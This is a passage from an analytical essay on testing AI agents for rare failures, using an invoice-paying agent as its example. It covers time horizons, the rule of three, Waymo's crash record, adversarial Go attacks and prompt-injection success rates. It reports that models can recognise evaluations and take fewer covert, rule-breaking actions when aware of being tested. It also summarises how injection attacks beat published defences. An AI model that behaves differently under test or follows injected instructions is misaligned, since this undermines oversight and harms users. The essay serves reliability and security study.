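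An agent's risk of failure can seem to fall over time even when it is constant within each task, because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have a half-life of 10 hours. The agent completes 59% of one-hour tasks. A single half-life would then predict 35% of two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 47% because it still does well on the easier kind. People who leave an agent alone for a long time therefore can't conclude from the curve alone that it becomes less likely to fail as it works through a given task.

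Tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't distinguish this from a risk of failure that falls during a task, however well METR measures the curve. Repeated runs help, because runs of the same task will agree more often if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Fithian's study of METR's data found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

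This suggests that a typical agent is closer to the steady one than to the erratic one, at least on software tasks. In another analysis that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría found that requiring four successes in a row shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. The factor would be 4 if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task.

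Using the repeated runs, Zhao found no model whose results showed the risk of failure falling during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising risk, as expected if errors compound. This finding rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and on METR's newer suite the result changes with how METR obtained the human times. To settle the question, Zhao wants researchers to test the same task at several lengths. The experiments on long execution come close to this, and they found a constant or rising risk, apart from the cliffs. Their tasks are simpler than real work, but they give no evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it runs.

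### How long another nine would take

The shape of the curve strongly affects forecasts. Horizons are shorter at higher reliability, so if they all double at the same steady pace, each extra nine of reliability takes as long to arrive as the shorter horizon takes to grow back to the original length. Ord assumed a doubling time of seven months, which gave a delay of about two years per nine.

Recent progress has been faster. Lee reports METR estimates of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The estimates doubled every three to four months. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and even the low end gives a doubling time of just under five months, so four months is a reasonable assumption.

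Under a constant risk, each further nine cuts the horizon to a tenth, which takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, to recover. But a constant risk doesn't fit Opus 4.5. A logistic curve through METR's two points for that model is:

- S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/289)^0.585), with t in minutes

On this curve, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about 50. Making up that loss takes 5.7 doublings of the horizon, or about 23 months. A Weibull curve through the same two points shortens the horizon even more.

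| Curve for Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Delay for each further nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 93 minutes | 4 minutes | 13 months |
| Logistic | 27 minutes | 7 seconds | 23 months |
| Weibull | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 28 months |

These figures, including the 99% horizon of seven seconds, extrapolate well beyond the data. They rest on two noisy estimates for one model and assume that the curve keeps its shape as models improve. When Hamilton compared curves on METR's data, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve did. Ord commented that the data don't show which curve to prefer, and called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

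The calculation does show how much depends on success rates that METR doesn't report. The Princeton letter estimates that autonomous work in areas such as critical infrastructure will need three to five nines, or 99.9% to 99.999%, and that no current agent comes close. Going from 99% to 99.999% would take a little over three years with a constant risk and almost six on the logistic curve. (The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly expects each nine to take about as much work as the last.)

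### Whether reliability simply arrives later

The same numbers can also be read more hopefully, as a sign that reliability improves as fast as capability but arrives later. METR found that the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. If both grow at the same rate, there is a fixed delay between one agent completing a task half the time and a successor completing it 80% of the time. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures and a doubling time of seven months, that delay is about 14 months. Opus 4.5 has a much wider gap between its two horizons, but with a doubling time of four months, the delay is again about 14 months.

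METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. If this is right, longer horizons are evidence that agents are becoming more reliable. In Ord's model this is true by definition, since halving the risk of failure per minute doubles the horizon at every success rate.

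This is compatible with Princeton's flat scores. If the runs of a task are independent, its outcome consistency falls as its success rate climbs from zero to 50%, and rises only after that. Agents that are improving at hard tasks may therefore look no more consistent for a while. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that developers keep moving on to harder tasks.

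The hopeful reading seems right at 80% reliability, where there is evidence of steady growth on METR's tasks, but it is much weaker at 99% and above. Even the 80% figures are less certain than they look, because METR reads them off the same fitted curve as the 50% figures. When Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, the 80% horizons moved by about a factor of ten. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Naam found slow growth at 80% in OpenAI's internal work, which suggests that the benchmark trend may not carry over to messier jobs.

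The delay also depends on the kind of work. METR's note on the limits of its measure reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent has to read a screen, than for software tasks. If horizons double every four months, an agent that pays invoices by clicking through a bank's website could be about two years behind one that writes code.

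## Showing by tests that serious failures are rare

Running each task five times can expose an erratic agent, but showing that serious failures are rare is harder. The company that uses an agent to pay invoices tolerates one wrongful payment per 100,000 invoices, and a test of a few hundred invoices can't distinguish an agent that fails at that rate from one that fails 100 times as often.

### The rule of three

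Suppose the agent has the same probability p of making a wrongful payment on every invoice, and the invoices are independent. The probability of getting through n invoices without one is then (1 − p)^n. The company wants to rule out any p so high that a clean run would have been unlikely, and by convention "unlikely" means a probability below 5%. The borderline value of p follows in three lines:

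- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small

By the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A thousand clean invoices therefore show only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the company's limit of one in 100,000. To show that the rate is below that limit, the company needs 300,000 clean invoices, which would take 300 days at 1,000 a day.

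If the agent makes one wrongful payment during the test, the company can still reach its target by testing it on more invoices. The probability of at most one failure in n trials is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is 4.74.

| Wrongful payments during the test | Invoices needed | Days at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 300 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 474 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 630 |
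| 5 | 1,051,000 | 1,051 |

The company has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans to stop at 300,000 but continues to 474,000 whenever it has seen exactly one failure, it gives a bad agent two chances to pass. An agent whose failure rate is right at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Good agents can fail the test too. An agent that makes an average of one wrongful payment per 200,000 invoices has half the error rate the company allows, but it has only a 22% chance of processing 300,000 invoices without a wrongful payment. Even an agent with a tenth of the allowed error rate would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

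The 95% also isn't the probability that the agent is good enough. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this probability depends on what the company believed before the test. The paper shows that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for some time without failure should give even odds that it will run for as long again. After 300,000 clean invoices, such an observer would see a 75% chance that the next 100,000 are all clean.

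### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft makers faced this problem long before AI developers did, and their requirements were much stricter. In their 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, such software fails about once every ten billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

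Finding and fixing bugs doesn't greatly shorten the testing time needed to show that serious failures are rare. Testing tends to reveal the bugs that cause frequent failures before the others, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

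Another hope was to build a very reliable system from several moderately reliable ones, but this works only if their errors are independent. If three programs vote on each decision and each is independently wrong once in a million times, two of them will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, probably in part because some inputs are hard for everyone. A company that has three agents check one another should expect them to fail together more often too, especially if they use the same language model.

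The testers also can't easily check that errors are independent. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, so the testers might assume independence and claim a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. A flight computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it for a billion hours of flight takes an enormous number of inputs. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing is enough. The invoice agent is closer to this second case, because a hundred copies could process 300,000 archived invoices in three days.

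Testing is expensive because somebody must decide whether each answer was right, a cost Butler and Finelli also point out. At £2 an invoice, checking all 300,000 would cost £600,000. Ordinary software could check some things more cheaply, such as whether the money went to the registered account, but it could not check whether the supplier's bill was honest.

Littlewood and Strigini thought there were two solutions. One was to accept a system on grounds other than a measured failure rate, as aviation regulators did. The other was to design the system's surroundings so that the software's failure rate doesn't have to be so low. They mention that British nuclear industry guidelines never assumed safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so engineers had to provide separate protection against the remaining risk.

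### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is the best example of anyone collecting this kind of evidence for a system that relies on machine learning. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would need to travel to provide such evidence. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

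Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. If they were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting this would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety." Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that the cars match the human injury rate would take only 3.9 million injury-free miles.

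Google started its self-driving project in 2009, but Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public in Phoenix until 2020, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). By 2015 the cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over. They passed a million miles with nobody at the wheel only in January 2023, as Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports. A million miles without a death would show only that the fatality rate was less than about 275 times the human rate. Waymo therefore had to rely on other evidence when it opened the service, and it collected most of its driverless miles afterwards.

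By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. That is about three serious crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true rate of serious crashes should be no more than about 13% of the human rate, provided that the human figure is right.

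Most of the work goes into estimating the crash rate of human drivers correctly. Waymo's researchers use police records of passenger vehicles in the same cities, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where the robotaxis drive most. They count all crashes, regardless of fault. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that aren't reported to the police. They use police reports to classify Waymo's own serious crashes, and if a report hasn't arrived in time, they mark the severity as unknown.

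Independent researchers at IIHS reached a similar conclusion with less data. They studied crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed minor incidents that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, which left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

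Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to comparing Waymo's new cars, full of expensive sensors, with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say the result may mostly demonstrate the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters for explaining why the robotaxis crash less. For a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi, the average human driver is closer to the right comparison, though a sober professional in a new car would be a better one.

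Waymo's record can't yet show how its cars compare with human drivers on deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so the reduction in deaths alone could be much smaller than 95%. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would need another four million miles to show that its cars are no worse. After a single death, it would need about 435 million miles in total, or roughly ten more months at its recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter. The national rate also includes country roads and freeways, while Waymo's data come only from urban roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

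### Recalls and repeated mistakes

Self-driving cars can have a low average crash rate and still repeat the same mistake in one unusual situation. The Austin school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, including one in which a student was crossing the street. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software, and said it had finished installing the fix the month before.

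In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents the agency was examining had happened after Waymo installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

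Waymo announced two more recalls the same month, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and others hadn't responded properly to police officers directing traffic by hand. Nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, but California barred the cars from its freeways and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

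These mistakes are consistent with the injury figures, since they were rare per mile and mostly caused no injuries. But millions of miles on city streets showed little about how the cars would handle freeway construction zones, and hundreds of thousands of uneventful trips showed little about how they would handle school buses. When every car runs the same software, any flaw in how it drives is shared by the whole fleet.

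### How agents break the assumptions

The rule of three relies on assumptions that Waymo can roughly meet, or at least correct for, but that are harder to meet for an agent that runs on a language model.

One assumption is that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300,000 invoices come from 3,000 suppliers, with 100 each, and the agent always treats invoices from the same supplier alike. Once it has handled one of them correctly, the other 99 add no information. The company has effectively run 3,000 trials, and the bound is one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. Real invoices from one supplier aren't identical, so the actual bound lies somewhere between these two. Repeated runs of the same invoice aren't independent either. In METR's data, most sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed.

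The trials must also resemble real use, since a failure rate holds only for the mix of inputs used to measure it. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can work well at one site and badly at another. Realistic trials are difficult to design for a general agent because its users keep finding new things to ask of it. Trials that use last year's invoices also leave out this year's new suppliers and the tricks thieves will invent next year.

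The RAND calculation also assumes that the vehicle and the way it is used stay the same, as Strigini points out in a message quoted in Derek Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Waymo's 271 million miles cover years of changing software, so they are better evidence of how its cars have performed over that period than of how the current version performs.

An agent may change before there is enough evidence that it is reliable. If a supplier replaces the model every 90 days, the invoice company processes at most 90,000 invoices with each version, which can show a failure rate of one in 30,000 at best. Changing the prompt or payment tool also creates a new system, as does fixing a bug, because the fix might introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini say that the only way to be confident about a fix is to run the repaired system for a long time without trouble.

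After a small update, the company can reasonably count some of the earlier good record, but past success is weaker evidence than it looks. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, someone who started with no opinion and has seen ten good updates in a row should still give the next one a one in 12 chance of being bad. They also note that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

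The invoice company has an advantage over Waymo. After staff have checked 300,000 archived invoices once, it can run a new model on the same archive in a few days and compare the answers. If the models disagree on 0.5% of the invoices, only 1,500 need checking by hand, at a cost of £3,000. This is a good way to notice that an update has broken something, but it's less useful for measuring the new model's failure rate, particularly if the developers have used the archive to improve the agent.

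### Agents that notice they are being tested

The calculation also assumes that an agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A brake can't detect that it is being tested, but a language model may, for example from a supplier's invented-sounding name or a bank website with only one customer. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge which of 1,000 conversations and task records, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given a random test and a random piece of real work, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human judges scored 0.92. Both the models and the humans did better on agents' tasks than on ordinary chats.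 This is a problem for testing agents, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it than in real use.

Those models had been asked to look for tests, but some models do so unprompted. In its 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations produced by an automated auditor. The model may sometimes have noticed a test without remarking on it, so the figure is probably a minimum.

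Models can behave differently when they notice they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. When they altered the models' written reasoning to make them more aware of being tested, the models took fewer covert actions. Making the models less aware had the opposite effect. The scenarios were designed to tempt a model to misbehave, so the effect may be smaller for routine work such as paying invoices. But even a small effect can matter to the company, because its limit is so low. An agent that is slightly less careful outside tests could pass a test of 300,000 artificial invoices and still exceed the limit on real ones.

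More realistic tests help, though capable models may get better at spotting those too. A more reliable solution for the invoice company is to let the agent process real incoming invoices while a clerk checks each payment before the bank releases it. Because the invoices are genuine, the agent sees few signs of a test. The company also gets its sample from real use, but it has to pay the clerk and wait the full 300 days.

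### Estimating rare failures from fewer trials

All the counts so far treat each trial as either a success or a failure. A tester can learn more by asking how close the agent came to failing. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of paying a thief on one invoice and a one-in-a-billion chance on another. It will usually pass a single test on either invoice, but the 1% chance is a serious warning.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic built a forecasting method on this idea. For each query in a sample, they estimate the probability that the model will produce a specified bad response. If the response is a specific piece of text, they can calculate this directly, since a language model gives a probability for each possible next word. For a broader behaviour, they can estimate it by running the query many times. They then extrapolate from only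 the highest probabilities in the sample to a much larger number of queries.

The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The share of queries whose probability of a bad response exceeds p should follow a simple rule when p is high:

- share of queries above p ≈ C × (−ln p)^a

The constants C and a come from fitting the highest values in the sample. As a result, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. In a made-up example with a factor of two-thirds, the worst cases for the invoice agent would look like this:

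| Invoices | Chance of a wrongful payment on the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 billion | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |

Someone who tested 1,000 of these invoices once each would probably see no failures, yet the trend is alarming. Erik Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing actions that gain power. Most of their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of what they later measured. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation and accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but not to certify the invoice agent, because a tenfold error could hide a failure rate of one in 10,000.

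The method also requires more testing for agents. A wrongful payment may result from 20 steps whose outcomes depend on websites and databases, so the tester can't read its probability from the model and has to repeat the whole task many times. The forecast assumes that future queries resemble the sample, so it is no better than the rule of three when thieves target the agent or the kind of work suddenly changes.

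Another approach, called importance sampling, is to test the dangerous cases more often than they occur and then adjust the results to match their real frequency. Suppose one real invoice in 10,000 is a corrected version of an earlier bill, and the company suspects that these confuse its agent. It tests the agent on 5,000 of them, and the agent pays 50 wrongly, a rate of 1%. Corrected bills therefore contribute one wrongful payment per million invoices, a tenth of the company's limit. Ordinary sampling would have needed 50 million invoices to find 50 such payments.

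Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on very small language models. They chose words that a model would produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and estimated how often each would occur using only about 65,000 runs. They could check the estimates because the models were small enough to run on about four billion inputs. They also tried fitting a probability distribution to the numbers the model calculates just before it chooses a word, and extending it to outputs they had never seen. Both methods were better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

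Those models were far smaller than the ones inside today's agents, and Wu and Hilton knew exactly how likely each input was. The invoice company could estimate how common corrected bills are, but it has no such estimate for most of the situations its agent might meet. Importance sampling also depends on finding inputs that cause the failure. If the company never thinks of testing corrected bills, and no search finds them, its estimated failure rate will leave them out and be too low.

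## Searching for the inputs that make the agent fail

Random testing is a slow way to find a rare failure. Suppose the invoice agent would pay a thief on one invoice in a billion. At 1,000 invoices a day, such an invoice would arrive by chance about once every 2,700 years on average, but a thief can search for one deliberately. Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that a flaw will be exposed either naturally or by an adversary.

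A tester can look for failures the way the thief would. Adversarial testing is a search with four steps:

1. Choose an input.
2. Run the agent and score how close it came to failing.
3. Change the input, keeping the changes that bring the agent closer to failure.
4. Repeat until the agent fails or the budget runs out.

For example, the tester might start with a bill for 100 chairs when only 98 arrived. The agent refers it to a clerk in all 20 runs. The tester then tries a bill for 1,000 screws when only 998 arrived, and the agent pays in full in 3 of the 20 runs. It seems to overlook small shortfalls, so the tester tries smaller ones next.

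Kohli compared this to exams in which each question depends on the earlier answers. Even a correct answer can help the tester. If a car drives safely across town, its driving gives clues about how it chooses its actions, and these suggest which route to try next.

The same kind of search can expose a bad test before anyone relies on it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of the language model Beam, describes giving attackers the marking scheme for a task and letting them look for ways to earn credit without doing the work. The invoice company could attack its own answer key the same way.

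### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds a failure proves the failure exists, but the company learns much less from a search that finds nothing. If the agent handles 300,000 invoices drawn at random from real work without an error, the company can claim a failure rate below one in 100,000. If a search program makes 300,000 attempts without finding a failure, the company can't claim any rate, because the attempts weren't a sample of real invoices and a better search might find a failure quickly.

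Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The value of this result depends on how hard the tester tried and how much they knew about the system. Simple programs find inputs that fool image classifiers more reliably than any human does. With language models, the programs are slow and expensive, and human experts regularly outdo them. On one set of scenarios and defences, the paper's automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a crowd of human attackers succeeded every time. A company that relied on the program alone would have judged almost a third of those cases safe.

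One sensible check is to plant a few known flaws in a copy of the agent and see whether the search finds them.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

The clearest example of what a search can find comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network on any position and get its output, but had no access to the network's internals.

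The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead) by tricking it into ending the game too early. Training this adversary took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

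The researchers repeated the attack against the repaired program and found a different flaw. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU days, about 14% of the total used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

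The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. KataGo's confidence also gave no warning that it would lose. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones.

Humans can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same trick against several other top programs.

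KataGo had been available since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it constantly. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw before. Kohli may be right that every defect eventually shows up in the real world, but these two had not after several years of heavy use.

### Three defences that new adversaries beat

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version of KataGo that did only a little search. After another 1,155 GPU days of training, the adversary was again winning 47% of games, with KataGo searching about 4,000 positions per move.

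In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One ran for nine rounds, and in each round an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the blind spot. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

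| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Trap positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Trap positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games needed only 6% as much computation as its victim, and the one that won 81% needed less than 5%. The first of these had found an entirely new trick, but most of the other adversaries used variations on the ring. A human who can avoid one variation can avoid them all, whereas KataGo seemed to have to learn each one separately. A human expert reproduced several of these attacks.

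The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games when its victim searched 512 positions per move won only 4% when the victim searched 4,096. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But Go ought to be an easy case. Unlike an agent that reads email, a Go program plays a game with a limited number of legal moves and has trained against an opponent from the start.

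### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An agent receives its user's instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it can confuse the two. Prompt injection places instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, web page or code file, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. A related attack is the jailbreak, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Prompt injection is the main danger for the invoice agent because strangers write much of what it reads.

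Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against these two attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests had usually relied on a fixed list of old attacks or a generic search program. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. Most of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

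Two of the defences reword or rearrange the text so that the model pays more attention to its user. The old attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but the new ones succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Detectors, which are separate models that screen text for attacks, did little better. Three of the four let through more than 90% of the new attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

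These figures show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is very weak evidence of safety. They don't mean that nine in ten attacks on a commercial agent would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested the defences one at a time, and their attackers often had information that a thief would lack, such as a detector's confidence score.

### Attack rates in 2026

The security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition in attacking AI agents, with support from AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in almost every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to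 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-message attacks, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. This seems too optimistic, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled people found the attacks that worked most widely. When Gray Swan tested the same Opus 4.5 with only very strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

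Newer models do better on some tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces figures that compare models by how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
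| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

For a single attempt on Opus 5, the rate was 0.2%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic also found no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three. According to the same article, OpenAI had said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

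Attack success rates also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced that last rate to 57.1%.

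### A 1% success rate and 100 tries

A low rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. The pass@k formula gives the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a 1% success rate and 100 attempts:

- 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 99% chance in 459. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the attacker would need 500 attempts for a 63% chance.

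Real attempts aren't independent. If they were, an attacker with a 4.7% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.5 would have succeeded 38% of the time within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because the model resists almost every attempt in some scenarios and fails quickly in others. The formula therefore overestimates the success of an attacker who is stuck with a hard scenario, but a real attacker can move on to an easier one.

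The number of attacks matters as much as the success rate, and the company doesn't control how many attacks thieves send. Suppose one of its 1,000 daily invoices is an attack. If 1% of attacks succeed, the agent makes one wrongful payment per 100,000 invoices, which uses up the company's whole allowance. If 0.2% succeed, wrongful payments use only a fifth of the allowance, but at ten attacks a day they would reach about twice the allowance.

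Thieves can also reuse attacks that work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had beaten, at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. A thief with a message that has already worked therefore has a chance of success closer to one in two than one in 500, and could collect a payment every other day by sending one email a day.

### Training on the failures

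The obvious use for a failure is to train on it. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail, add them to its training with the correct response, and repeat. The weakness is that the model trains only on cases the adversary thought of. (A mathematical proof that covers every small change to an input doesn't have this gap.)

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) describes an early attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to make a language model extremely reliable in this way. Their model continued stories, and the researchers wanted it never to write a continuation in which somebody got hurt. A second model, the classifier, rejected any continuation that seemed at all likely to describe an injury. Contractors, some using a tool that suggested changes to the text, looked for injuries the classifier would miss,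 and the researchers trained the classifier on what they found.

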